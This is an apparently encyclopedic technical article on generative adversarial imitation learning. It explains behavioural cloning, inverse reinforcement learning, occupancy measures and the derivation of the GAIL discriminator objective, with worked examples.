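# Generative adversarial imitation learning: how a discriminator recovers a policy from demonstrations, and why the method is risk-neutral

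## Learning a policy from an expert's recorded behaviour

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a program to act like an expert, using recordings of the expert and an environment to practise in. Ho and Ermon (2016) introduced it in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* and tested it on simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid figure walk. It belongs to imitation learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from demonstrations rather than from a hand-written score. "Generative adversarial" refers to the generative adversarial network, a method introduced two years earlier that trains one neural network against another.

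### The problem and its vocabulary

When a driver is keeping a car in its lane on a highway, the *state* $s$ is the car's situation at a given moment: its distance from the lane centre, its heading, its speed and the gap to the car in front. The *action* $a$ is how much the driver steers and accelerates next. A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability $\pi(a|s)$ of each action in each state. It uses probabilities because people don't always act the same way in the same situation. *Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks* (Kuefler, Morton and colleagues, 2017) applied GAIL to this task. The state was a list of 51 numbers, updated ten times a second. The policy was a neural network that turned this list into a normal distribution over turn rates and accelerations, and the program drew the next action from that distribution.

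*Transition probabilities* $P(s'|s,a)$ give the chance of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. They cover both the physics of the car and the behaviour of the surrounding traffic, so the same steering can lead to different next states. A *trajectory* is the alternating sequence of states and actions recorded in one run of a policy. The whole setup is a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A *Markovian policy* likewise depends only on the current state (and, in tasks of fixed length, the time step).

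A *cost* $c(s,a)$ scores each state-action pair, lower being better. Much of the literature uses rewards, which are costs with the sign turned round. To score a whole run one adds up the costs, usually with a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the weight of later steps, and the quantity of interest is the expected total:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c(s,a)] = \mathbb{E}\big[\,c(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\, c(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 c(s_2,a_2) + \cdots\,\big]$$

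Suppose each step outside the lane has a cost of 1, each step inside it has a cost of 0, and $\gamma = 0.99$. A car that is outside the lane only at $t = 100$ has a total discounted cost of about 0.37, while a car that is outside from the start and never returns has a total of 100. The expectation averages these totals over the randomness in the starting state, the policy's choice of actions, and the traffic.

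Given a cost function, reinforcement learning can search by trial and error for a policy with a low expected total cost. But the cost function is often hard to specify. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) lists what a driver weighs: following distance, the kerb, pedestrians, a reasonable speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and not changing lanes too often. A cost function would need an exact weight for each. Abbeel and Ng wrote that they could both drive competently but did not believe they could specify such a function for "driving well". Showing someone how to drive is much easier than choosing these weights.

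GAIL addresses a narrow version of this problem. The learner has a fixed set of trajectories from an expert policy, $\pi_E$. It cannot query the expert further and receives no cost or reward signal, but it can act in the environment or a simulator and observe the resulting states. It succeeds if it does about as well as the expert on a cost function that it never sees.

In 2016 there were two main ways to learn a policy under these conditions, behavioural cloning and inverse reinforcement learning. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) still names them as the two major classes of imitation learning.

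### Behavioural cloning

The simpler approach needs no simulator. It uses ordinary supervised learning to fit a policy that predicts the expert's action from each recorded state. Training typically minimises $-\log \pi(a|s)$ averaged over the recordings, which raises the probability the policy assigns to the expert's actions.

In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau described ALVINN, an early system of this kind that steered a real van. Its network had five hidden units, took in a 30-by-32 image of the road and put out a steering direction. Trained on about five minutes of a person's driving, it could follow roads at up to 20 miles per hour. Pomerleau recognised that the network would sooner or later stray from the middle of the road, and that recordings of a competent driver contain no examples of getting back there. To supply those examples,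 software shifted and rotated each camera image into 14 extra views, as if the van stood elsewhere on the road, and corrected the steering direction to match. This requires knowing the camera's geometry and the right correction, and for most tasks nobody has that kind of knowledge.

This difficulty is called covariate shift, a mismatch between the data a model trains on and the data it meets in use. In imitation learning, the learner's own actions cause the mismatch because they determine which states it meets. A small steering error puts the car slightly off centre, where there is less recorded data, so the next prediction is worse and the car moves further off. Kuefler and colleagues noted that cloned models do well at simple car-following, where the data can cover the possible states, but that cloned models of general driving, where the car can leave the lane, had stayed accurate for only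 a few seconds.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a rate on the damage, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate as follows. Let a task last $T$ steps, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let the cloned policy pick a wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ in the states the expert visits. Then its expected total cost $J(\pi)$ satisfies

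$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi_E) + T^2\epsilon$$

The bound is quadratic in $T$ because the first mistake can happen at any of $T$ steps, each with probability about $\epsilon$, and a mistake from which the policy never recovers can spoil up to $T$ further steps. For ten seconds of driving at ten decisions a second, an error rate of one in a thousand allows an extra cost of up to 10, out of a possible 100. If every mistake spoiled only its own step, the extra cost would be 0.1. Ross and colleagues note that the bound is tight, since the extra cost does grow quadratically on some tasks.

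How much this worst case matters is less settled than it was. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can avoid the quadratic growth, even if it can keep querying the expert. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied cloning with the logarithmic loss given above, under the common assumption that a single network serves every time step. They proved that the number of demonstrations needed then grows only linearly with the length of the task if the expert is deterministic, though growth can still be quadratic if the expert randomises. In their experiments on a simulated walker and an Atari game, the imitator's shortfall relative to the total available reward did not get worse as the task got longer.

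Errors can grow even faster when actions are continuous, such as steering angles. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) describes control problems where the error grows exponentially with the length of the task, even though the system being controlled is stable. Foster and colleagues' walker also has continuous actions but showed no such growth, so continuous actions evidently don't always cause it. Drift also occurs in language models. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) reports a test of two language models cloned from another model's runs on software tasks. Over 50 runs on each of ten problems, the cloned models' histories moved further from the expert's as the runs went on.

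One remedy is to keep consulting the expert during training. Ross and colleagues' DAgger algorithm runs the learner's policy, asks the expert what it would have done in each state the learner reached, adds the answers to the data and retrains. The extra cost then grows in proportion to $T$ rather than $T^2$, provided the expert could recover quickly if it took over after a wrong action. GAIL's setting rules this out because the learner has only the recordings and cannot query the expert.

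### Inverse reinforcement learning

The second route is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which looks for a cost function under which the expert's behaviour is optimal. Ordinary reinforcement learning then finds a policy that does well under that cost. The policy acts in the environment during training, so it encounters the consequences of its own mistakes before it is put to use. For example, when a car has drifted towards the edge of the lane, the policy has no recorded action to copy, but it can still learn to steer back because doing so lowers the cost under a sensible cost function.

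Many different cost functions fit the same recordings of an expert. A cost of zero everywhere fits, because it makes every policy optimal, and so do many less trivial functions. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, an early treatment by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, identifies this degeneracy as a key issue. Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Observation*, add that several policies may also explain the same demonstrations. A common response is to choose the most random policy consistent with the demonstrations, because it assumes the least.

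Abbeel and Ng developed a method that works despite this ambiguity. They assumed that the unknown reward function is a weighted sum of known features, such as whether the car has just hit another or is in the middle lane. Their algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy. In each round, it finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, solves the reinforcement learning problem for those weights, and adds the resulting policy to the collection. It stops when the margin is negligible. At that point, no weights within a fixed overall size put the expert clearly ahead of every policy in the collection, and a suitable random mixture of those policies performs nearly as well as the expert whatever the true weights are, so the algorithm does not need to identify them.

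Each turn of that loop, though, requires solving a complete reinforcement learning problem. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, call this counter-intuitive, since it replaces the fairly easy problem of copying an expert with a hard problem that must be solved repeatedly. They also proved that on some tasks the standard methods need on the order of $|A|^T$ interactions, where $|A|$ is the number of available actions and $T$ is the number of steps. With three steering choices and twenty steps, that is about 3.5 billion interactions. Real tasks seldom require that many, but the repeated reinforcement learning was the main obstacle to using IRL in large environments when Ho and Ermon took up the problem.

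### A classifier in place of the cost

Generative adversarial imitation learning borrows from the generative adversarial network, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets* to produce artificial data such as images. One network, the generator, turns random noise into samples. Another, the discriminator, receives a mixture of real and generated samples and estimates the probability that each is real. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator to classify better and adjusting the generator to make it classify worse. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the discriminator to police and the generator to counterfeiters. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs $p_{\text{data}}(x) / (p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x))$, where $p_{\text{data}}$ and $p_g$ are the probabilities of sample $x$ in the real and generated data.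 A sample twice as common in the real data therefore scores two thirds, and if the two distributions are identical, every sample scores one half. Conversely, if the best possible discriminator outputs one half for every sample, the generator has reproduced the real distribution exactly. A weak discriminator may output one half much sooner because it misses remaining differences.

Ho and Ermon questioned why inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) should learn a cost function when the aim is to act like the expert, since learning one "fails to directly yield actions". Their method drops the separate stage of recovering a cost function. The policy is the generator, and it produces state-action pairs by acting in the environment. A classifier is trained to distinguish these pairs from the expert's. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy towards pairs that the classifier attributes to the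 expert, the classifier is trained again on fresh behaviour, and the two steps repeat. The classifier's output in effect serves as a provisional cost, revised at every round, and no round has to solve a reinforcement learning problem to the end.

This method handles a case that cloning handles badly, such as when a half-trained policy lets the car drift a metre towards the shoulder. The recordings contain almost nothing like this, so the classifier readily labels those pairs as the learner's, and the policy is penalised. Because reinforcement learning counts later penalties as well as immediate ones, it also penalises the slack steering a few seconds earlier that caused the drift. The expert never has to demonstrate a recovery, but the learner needs a great deal of practice. In Ho and Ermon's experiments, the method needed about as much interaction with the environment as reinforcement learning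 had needed to train the experts from the true cost function.

The classifier takes one state-action pair at a time, and training matches how often, on average, the learner and the expert visit each pair (their occupancy measures). The method therefore evaluates a policy by averages. A policy with a cost of 10 on every run has the same expected cost as one with a cost of 0 on 90% of runs and 100 on the other 10%. An objective built on expectations is *risk-neutral*, meaning that it ranks these two policies equally.

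## Occupancy measures

The *occupancy measure* $\rho_\pi$ of a policy $\pi$, the quantity that GAIL matches, gives every state-action pair a number for how often the policy visits it. In Ho and Ermon's definition,

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \pi(a|s)\,\big[\,P(s_0 = s) + \gamma\, P(s_1 = s) + \gamma^2 P(s_2 = s) + \cdots\big]$$

Here $P(s_t = s)$ is the probability that a run of the policy is in state $s$ at step $t$. The sum in brackets adds these probabilities over all steps, with less weight on later ones. Multiplying by $\pi(a|s)$ keeps only the share of visits to $s$ on which the policy takes action $a$. In *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008) call the result the "expected (discounted) number of visits" to the pair.

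The entries of an occupancy measure sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$, rather than to 1 as in a probability distribution. At each step the run is at exactly one state-action pair, so step $t$ adds $\gamma^t$ to the total, and $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \cdots = 1/(1-\gamma)$. The total is 10 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$. Some works, including *Reinforcement Learning* (Cevher, 2025) and *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026), multiply every entry by $1-\gamma$ to get a true distribution. Each rescaled entry is the probability that the run ends at that pair if every step has a chance of $1-\gamma$ of being the last. The two versions contain the same information, and the formulas below use Ho and Ermon's unscaled version.

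Consider a task with two states. Every run starts in state A, where "stay" returns to A and "go" leads to B. State B is absorbing, meaning that a run which enters it never leaves, and it has only one action. The policy chooses "stay" and "go" with probability 0.5 each, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The chance of still being in A at step $t$ is $0.5^t$, so the discounted number of visits to A is $1 + 0.45 + 0.45^2 + \cdots = 1/0.55 \approx 1.818$. Half of these visits go to each action:

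$$\rho(A,\text{stay}) = \rho(A,\text{go}) \approx 0.909, \qquad \rho(B) \approx 8.182$$

The value for B is what remains of the total of 10.

### Expected cost as a weighted sum

For any cost function $c$, the expected total cost of a policy is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c(s,a)] = \sum_{s,a} c(s,a)\,\rho_\pi(s,a)$$

The left side adds up costs in order of time. The right side adds up the same costs pair by pair, as one might total a shopping bill by multiplying each price by the quantity bought. RL Theory's *The Fundamental Theorem*, a set of lecture notes, derives the identity by writing the cost at step $t$ as a sum over all pairs, in which only the pair that the run is at counts. Taking the expectation replaces "the run is at this pair" with its probability:

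$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] = \sum_{s,a} c(s,a)\sum_t \gamma^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a \mid \pi)$$

The inner sum is $\rho_\pi(s,a)$. In the two-state task, suppose "stay" costs 1, "go" costs 3 and B costs nothing. The expected total cost is $0.909 \times 1 + 0.909 \times 3 \approx 3.64$. If B costs 0.1 per step instead, the total rises by 0.818. The occupancy measure is the same in both calculations because it depends on the policy and the environment but not on the costs.

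Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same expected total cost under every cost function, including the one that the learner in GAIL never observes. Conversely, policies with the same expected total cost under every cost function must have the same occupancy measure, because a cost of 1 on a single state-action pair and 0 everywhere else has an expected total equal to that pair's entry in $\rho$.

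If the match is only approximate, the difference in expected cost is at most the largest absolute cost times the summed absolute differences between the two tables. Bergerault and colleagues compare this bound with the one for behavioural cloning. With a single agent and rewards between −1 and 1, a mismatch of $\epsilon$ between the rescaled occupancy measures reduces value by at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. An average mismatch of $\epsilon$ between action probabilities, measured in the states the expert visits, can reduce it by up to $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, the limits are 0.1 and 10. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ is the discounted counterpart of cloning's $T^2$. The comparison somewhat favours occupancy matching, because a small $\epsilon$ is harder to reach when the learner's own runs must stay close to the expert's.

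### Flow constraints

A table of non-negative numbers that sum to 10 need not be an occupancy measure. In the two-state task, no policy could have 5 visits to "stay", 5 to "go" and none to B, because every "go" leads to B. The valid tables are those that satisfy, for every state $s$,

$$\sum_a \rho(s,a) = \gamma\sum_{s',a'} \rho(s',a')\,P(s|s',a') + p_0(s), \qquad \rho \ge 0$$

where $p_0(s)$ is the probability of starting in $s$. These are the *Bellman flow constraints*. *Flow* is meant quite literally, and *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of models of how people choose routes and activities, uses the same equation for travellers: what is at a state equals what started there plus the discounted amount arriving from elsewhere.

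For B, no episodes start there, 0.909 arrives from "go", and 8.182 arrives from B itself. The right side is therefore $0.9 \times (0.909 + 8.182) \approx 8.182$, which matches B's occupancy. For A, the right side is $1 + 0.9 \times 0.909 \approx 1.818$. Adding the equations over all states gives the total of $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the total needs no separate constraint.

The constraints are linear in $\rho$, meaning that each entry is multiplied only by known numbers. If two tables satisfy them, so does any weighted average of the two, because averaging preserves both the equations and non-negativity. The set of valid occupancy measures is therefore *convex*: it contains the whole line segment between any two of its members. For finite numbers of states and actions it is a polytope, a shape with flat faces, as *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out. In the two-state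 task it is a line segment, because setting $\rho(A,\text{stay})$ to a value $x$ between 0 and 10 fixes the other entries at $\rho(A,\text{go}) = 1 - 0.1x$ and $\rho(B) = 9 - 0.9x$.

| Probability of "stay" in A | $\rho(A,\text{stay})$ | $\rho(A,\text{go})$ | $\rho(B)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 0.909 | 0.909 | 8.182 |
| 10/11 (about 0.909) | 5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

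Averaging two occupancy measures gives a different policy from averaging the action probabilities. The midpoint between the occupancy measures of "always go" and "always stay" is the third row of the table, whose policy stays about 91% of the time, whereas averaging the action probabilities gives the second row. Expected cost is a complicated function of the action probabilities because a policy's choices compound from step to step, but it is a weighted sum of the entries of $\rho$. Ho and Ermon use this to turn problems over policies into convex problems over occupancy measures, where any local minimum is also a global one. This guarantee does not carry over when the unknowns are the weights of a neural network instead of the entries of $\rho$.

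### From visits back to a policy

The policy can be read off its occupancy measure by dividing each entry by the total for its state:

$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{\rho(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\rho(s,a')}$$

In the two-state task, the probability of "stay" is $0.909/1.818 = 0.5$. Syed and colleagues proved that every table satisfying the flow constraints is the occupancy measure of the policy given by this ratio. Ho and Ermon restate the result as a one-to-one correspondence between valid occupancy measures and stationary Markovian policies, which use the same rule at every step.

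The proof starts from a fixed policy $\pi$ and asks which tables satisfy

$$\rho(s,a) = \pi(a|s)\Big[\gamma\sum_{s',a'}\rho(s',a')\,P(s|s',a') + p_0(s)\Big]$$

A policy's occupancy measure is the only solution to that policy's flow equations because $\gamma$ is below 1. If there were two solutions, the starting terms would cancel in their difference, leaving a table equal to $\gamma$ times itself moved forward one step. Moving the table forward spreads its numbers over other state-action pairs but can't increase their total absolute size, so that total is at most $\gamma$ times itself and must be zero. Any table that satisfies the flow constraints also defines a policy, computed by dividing each entry by the total for its state. The table solves this policy's equations by construction, so it is this policy's occupancy measure.

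The correspondence fails only in states that the policy never visits, where the ratio is $0/0$ and any action probabilities will do. Bergerault and colleagues therefore state the result for visited states only. This does not matter for a single learner that matches the expert exactly, since the learner never visits those states either. It can matter in games with several players, because an opponent who deviates may steer play into states the expert never reached. Bergerault and colleagues describe games in which a policy with exactly the expert's occupancy measure is badly exploitable for this reason.

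The theorem implies that matching visit counts is enough to imitate the expert. A learner that reproduces the expert's occupancy measure must take each action with the expert's probability in every state the expert visits, even though it is given neither those probabilities nor a cost function. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts comparing two policies by their long-run pattern of visits with comparing them by whether they take the same action in the same state.

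When the transition probabilities are known and the task is small, one can solve for $\rho$ directly. Syed and colleagues treated its entries as the unknowns of a linear program. They assumed that the true reward was a weighted average of known reward functions, and looked for the $\rho$ that maximised the margin over the expert under whichever function made that margin smallest. On a 48-by-48 grid with 2,304 such functions, this took about 11 seconds to find a policy with at least 95% of the expert's value, against 1,128 seconds for the fastest of the three alternatives they tested. On that grid, $\rho$ has 9,216 entries, one for each of four moves in each square. By contrast, the driving state used by Kuefler and colleagues has 51 numbers, which would allow over two quadrillion states even if each number could take only two values.

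### Samples, states and trajectories

We can estimate the occupancy measure from recordings of the expert. For each state-action pair, we add $\gamma^t$ every time the expert visits it at step $t$, then average the totals over the recordings. If the only recording in the two-state task is "stay", "stay", "go", followed by B forever, the estimates are 1.9 for "stay", 0.81 for "go" and 7.29 for B. The estimated probability of "stay" is then $1.9/(1.9 + 0.81) \approx 0.70$. The true probability is 0.5, and more recordings bring the estimate closer to it.

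Ho and Ermon point out that in large environments, most entries of the estimated occupancy measure will be exactly zero, so matching it exactly would forbid the learner every state-action pair the expert happened not to visit in the recordings. If a driver was recorded steering 1.3 degrees at a certain spot, the learner could not steer 1.4 degrees there. Practical methods therefore need a looser comparison than entry-by-entry equality.

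Recordings also end, so they leave out some of the discounted visits. At $\gamma = 0.99$, these visits total 100, and a recording of 100 steps misses about 37 of them. If the recording stops because the run has reached an absorbing state, the missing visits all belong to that state, and in the two-state example they make up 82% of the table. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) addresses this in adversarial imitation by representing absorbing states explicitly for both the expert and the learner, with an extra input that marks them.

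Adding up $\rho(s,a)$ over actions gives the discounted visits to each state, but policies that behave very differently can have the same state visits. On an empty road, a driver who signals before changing lanes and one who doesn't may pass through the same positions at the same speeds. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) gives the extreme case, in which actions have no effect on the next state and so all policies share one distribution over states. Bergerault and colleagues construct a three-state game in which two joint policies each spend a third of their time in every state, but one earns an average reward of 2/3 per step and the other −1. In the two-state task, though, the visits to A are enough to identify the policy, because only "go" leads out of A.

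The distribution over whole trajectories contains more information than the occupancy measure. It gives the probability of each complete sequence of states and actions, from which one can compute how often each state-action pair occurs. In *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) work with fixed-length tasks and keep a separate table of visits for each time step, but even those tables don't record which pairs occurred in the same run.

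Some experts have memory, such as a human driver who remembers the motorcycle that went into the blind spot three seconds ago. For such a policy, $\pi(a|s)$ is no longer a fixed number, but the discounted count of visits, $\sum_t \gamma^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a)$, is still well defined. RL Theory states that for any policy, with or without memory, and any given distribution of starting states, some Markovian policy has the same occupancy measure. The ratio above gives that policy, so a Markovian learner can match the visits of an expert with memory. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) treats the general case, including ensembles of policies and policies that change while running.

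A policy that matches the expert's occupancy measure need not match the expert's runs. Suppose an expert in the two-state task tosses a coin before each run to decide whether to always stay or always go. Half of the runs never leave A, and the other half leave at the first step. The average of the two occupancy measures is 5, 0.5 and 4.5, which is also the occupancy measure of the Markovian policy that stays with probability 10/11. Under that policy, only one run in eleven leaves at the first step, but every run eventually leaves with probability 1. The two policies have the same expected total cost under every cost function, though the totals of their individual runs can be spread quite differently. Two Markovian policies with the same occupancy measure can't differ in this way, because they act identically in every state they visit. The difference also doesn't arise if the state contains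 the full history, as it does for a language model when the state is all the text so far.

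## How the GAIL objective is derived

Exact matching of occupancy measures is too strict for large environments, so GAIL needs a softer measure of mismatch. Ho and Ermon derived one by studying the policy that results when inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) finds a cost function and reinforcement learning then optimises it. They proved that the two stages together bring the learner's occupancy measure close to the expert's. The way IRL penalises cost functions determines how closeness is measured, and GAIL uses a penalty that turns the comparison into a classification problem.

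### IRL followed by reinforcement learning

The derivation starts from maximum causal entropy IRL, a form of IRL that favours random policies when the evidence leaves a choice. The *causal entropy* of a policy is the expected discounted randomness of its actions:

$$H(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[-\log \pi(a|s)]$$

A policy that always takes the same action in a given state has an entropy of 0. In the two-state task from the previous section, a policy that stays in A with probability 0.5 makes 1.818 discounted visits to A. Each visit contributes $\log 2 \approx 0.693$, so $H \approx 1.26$. Entropy is highest when the policy stays with probability 0.835, because staying leads to more choices later and B offers none.

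Given a cost function, the reinforcement learning stage looks for a policy that is both cheap and random:

$$\text{RL}(c) = \arg\min_\pi \; -H(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_\pi[c(s,a)]$$

The IRL stage looks for the cost function:

$$\text{IRL}_\psi(\pi_E) = \arg\max_c \; -\psi(c) + \Big(\min_\pi -H(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_\pi[c(s,a)]\Big) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[c(s,a)]$$

The bracket is the best score that any policy can reach under $c$. Subtracting the expert's expected cost favours cost functions under which the expert does well and other policies do badly. Because $c$ can be any function of state and action, it could easily overfit a small set of demonstrations. The penalty $\psi(c)$ guards against this. It must be convex, meaning the penalty on an average of two cost functions is never more than the average of their penalties. In *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Song, Ren and colleagues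 (2018) note that the penalty also helps to choose among the many reward functions that fit the same demonstrations.

Suppose the expert in the two-state task stays with probability 0.5, and set $\psi$ to zero. If all costs are zero, reinforcement learning returns the most random policy, whose discounted count of "stay" actions is 3.36, compared with 0.909 for the expert. Raising the cost of "stay" lowers this count. When that cost is 0.624 and the others are zero, reinforcement learning returns the expert's policy. Costs of 0.724 for "stay" and 1 for "go" give the same policy, so the cost function is not unique even though the policy is.

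### The policy that the two stages produce

Ho and Ermon's Proposition 3.2 describes the resulting policy without mentioning a cost function:

$$\text{RL} \circ \text{IRL}_\psi(\pi_E) = \arg\min_\pi \; -H(\pi) + \psi^*(\rho_\pi - \rho_{\pi_E})$$

The function $\psi^*$ is the *convex conjugate* of $\psi$:

$$\psi^*(\rho_\pi - \rho_{\pi_E}) = \max_c \; \sum_{s,a} \big(\rho_\pi(s,a) - \rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)\big)\,c(s,a) \; - \; \psi(c)$$

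The sum is the learner's expected cost minus the expert's. The conjugate is therefore the maximum, over all cost functions, of this difference minus the penalty $\psi$ assigns to the cost function. If $\psi$ penalises most cost functions heavily, few differences between the two policies can increase the conjugate much, whereas almost any difference can if $\psi$ is lenient.

The proof writes both stages in terms of one function. Since policies and occupancy measures correspond one to one, $\rho$ can stand for the policy:

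$$L(\rho, c) = -H(\rho) - \psi(c) + \sum_{s,a}\big(\rho(s,a) - \rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)\big)\,c(s,a)$$

For a fixed cost function, $L$ is strictly convex in $\rho$, because expected cost is linear in $\rho$ and Ho and Ermon show that entropy is strictly concave in it. For a fixed $\rho$, $L$ is concave in $c$. The set of valid occupancy measures is convex and bounded. Under these conditions a standard minimax theorem applies, and the order of the two optimisations makes no difference:

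$$\min_\rho \max_c L(\rho,c) = \max_c \min_\rho L(\rho,c)$$

The right side is the IRL problem, solved by some cost function $\tilde c$. The left side is the problem in Proposition 3.2, solved by some $\rho_A$. Because the two sides are equal, $(\rho_A, \tilde c)$ is a *saddle point* of $L$, which means that $\rho_A$ minimises $L$ when the cost function is held at $\tilde c$, and $\tilde c$ maximises $L$ when $\rho$ is held at $\rho_A$. Reinforcement learning on $\tilde c$ solves the same minimisation over $\rho$. Since $L$ is strictly convex in $\rho$, it has only one minimiser, so reinforcement learning must return $\rho_A$.

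The last step needs the entropy term. Without it, an expert who stays half the time is optimal only if staying and going are equally good. Every policy is then optimal, so reinforcement learning could return any of them.

In optimisation terms, policy and cost are *dual* to each other. This duality appears in the problem of finding the most random policy whose occupancy measure equals the expert's, with one equality constraint for each state-action pair. The standard method assigns a Lagrange multiplier to each constraint and adjusts the multipliers until the constraints hold. Ho and Ermon show that these multipliers are the costs that IRL recovers when $\psi$ is constant. In the example, the multiplier is the cost of 0.624 per visit that reduces the use of "stay" from 3.36 to 0.909. In each round of an older IRL algorithm, reinforcement learning finds the best policy for the current costs,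 and the algorithm then updates the costs.

The theorem assumes that a best cost function exists. If the expert always leaves A and $\psi$ is constant, no finite cost on "stay" reproduces the expert's policy, because the entropy term keeps the probability of staying above zero. Raising the cost only brings the policy closer to the expert's.

### A constant penalty and a restricted class of costs

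If $\psi$ is constant, any difference between the occupancy measures makes $\psi^*$ infinite, because the cost on a mismatched pair can grow without limit. The learner must then match the expert exactly. When recordings replace the true $\rho_{\pi_E}$, this requirement is too strict and sometimes impossible to meet. Suppose an action on an icy road leads to a skid half of the time, but two of the three recordings of it contain a skid. No policy can reproduce that ratio, because a policy can't change how often the action causes a skid. Even with perfect data, exact matching would impose one constraint for every state-action pair, far too many for a network with a limited number of weights.

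A more practical choice is an indicator penalty, which is zero for cost functions in some chosen class $\mathcal{C}$ and infinite for all others. With $c$ short for $c(s,a)$, the conjugate becomes

$$\psi^*(\rho_\pi - \rho_{\pi_E}) = \max_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \; \big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[c] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[c]\big)$$

This is the objective of *apprenticeship learning*, which is to find a policy that does at least as well as the expert under every cost function in a class. Abbeel and Ng use weighted sums of known features, where the weight vector has Euclidean length at most 1. The maximum difference between the learner's and the expert's expected costs is then the Euclidean distance between their expected feature totals. Syed and Schapire's game-theoretic version uses non-negative weights that sum to 1, so the maximum is the largest amount by which the learner's expected total exceeds the expert's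 on any single feature.

Suppose the features count steps outside the lane and steps too close to the car in front. If the expert's expected totals are 2 and 3 and the learner's are 3 and 5, Abbeel and Ng's objective is $\sqrt{1^2 + 2^2} \approx 2.24$ and Syed and Schapire's is 2. If the learner's totals are 1 and 2, the first objective is 1.41, because it penalises any difference from the expert. The second is −1, because it treats totals below the expert's as an improvement. This is useful when lower totals really are better, but it is no longer imitation.

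Such classes scale well. Ho, Jayesh Gupta and Ermon had already used them to train large neural-network policies in environments with hundreds of observation dimensions. Their algorithm alternated between computing the worst cost function in the class with a simple formula and taking one policy step to reduce the expected cost under it. GAIL kept this alternation.

But the class may not contain a cost function that explains the expert's behavior. If no feature records the use of indicators, a driver who never signals can match the expert perfectly. Ho and Ermon's comparison shows how much the choice of class can affect the results. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Abbeel and Ng's class with four demonstrations gave an average reward of 3,572, level with the expert's 3,571. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the same class gave −2,053, far below the −70 of a random policy.

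### The GAIL penalty

Ho and Ermon wanted a penalty that allows almost any cost function but doesn't demand an exact match. They chose

$$\psi_{GA}(c) = \begin{cases}\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[g(c(s,a))] & \text{if } c < 0 \text{ everywhere}\\ +\infty & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad g(x) = -x - \log(1 - e^x)$$

All costs are negative, so the worst cost a state-action pair can have is one near zero. The function $g$ has its minimum of 1.39 at $x = -\log 2 \approx -0.69$. As $x$ approaches zero, $g$ rises steeply and without limit, reaching 2.45 at −0.1 and 4.62 at −0.01. As $x$ becomes more negative, $g$ grows roughly linearly, reaching 5.01 at −5. The penalty is therefore heavy for a cost function that gives the expert's own choices costs near zero. The penalty averages $g$ over the expert's data, so pairs that the expert never visits can have any negative cost without a penalty.

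The odd shape of $g$ makes sense once it goes into the conjugate. For a single state-action pair, the quantity to maximise is

$$(\rho_\pi - \rho_{\pi_E})\,c - \rho_{\pi_E}\big[-c - \log(1-e^c)\big] = \rho_\pi\, c + \rho_{\pi_E}\log(1 - e^c)$$

The $-x$ in $g$ has cancelled the expert's share of the linear term. Now let $D = e^c$, which lies between 0 and 1 because $c$ is negative. The right side becomes $\rho_\pi \log D + \rho_{\pi_E}\log(1-D)$, and summing over all pairs gives

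$$\psi_{GA}^*(\rho_\pi - \rho_{\pi_E}) = \max_{D}\; \big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log D] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\log(1 - D)]\big)$$

This is the usual training objective of a classifier that estimates the probability $D$ that a state-action pair came from the learner. Finding the cost function that best separates the learner from the expert is therefore the same as training this classifier, with $c = \log D$.

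For an ideal classifier, the maximum equals the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures minus a constant, $2\log 2/(1-\gamma)$. In Ho and Ermon's version,

$$D_{JS}(\rho_\pi, \rho_{\pi_E}) = D_{KL}(\rho_\pi \,\|\, m) + D_{KL}(\rho_{\pi_E} \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(\rho_\pi + \rho_{\pi_E})$$

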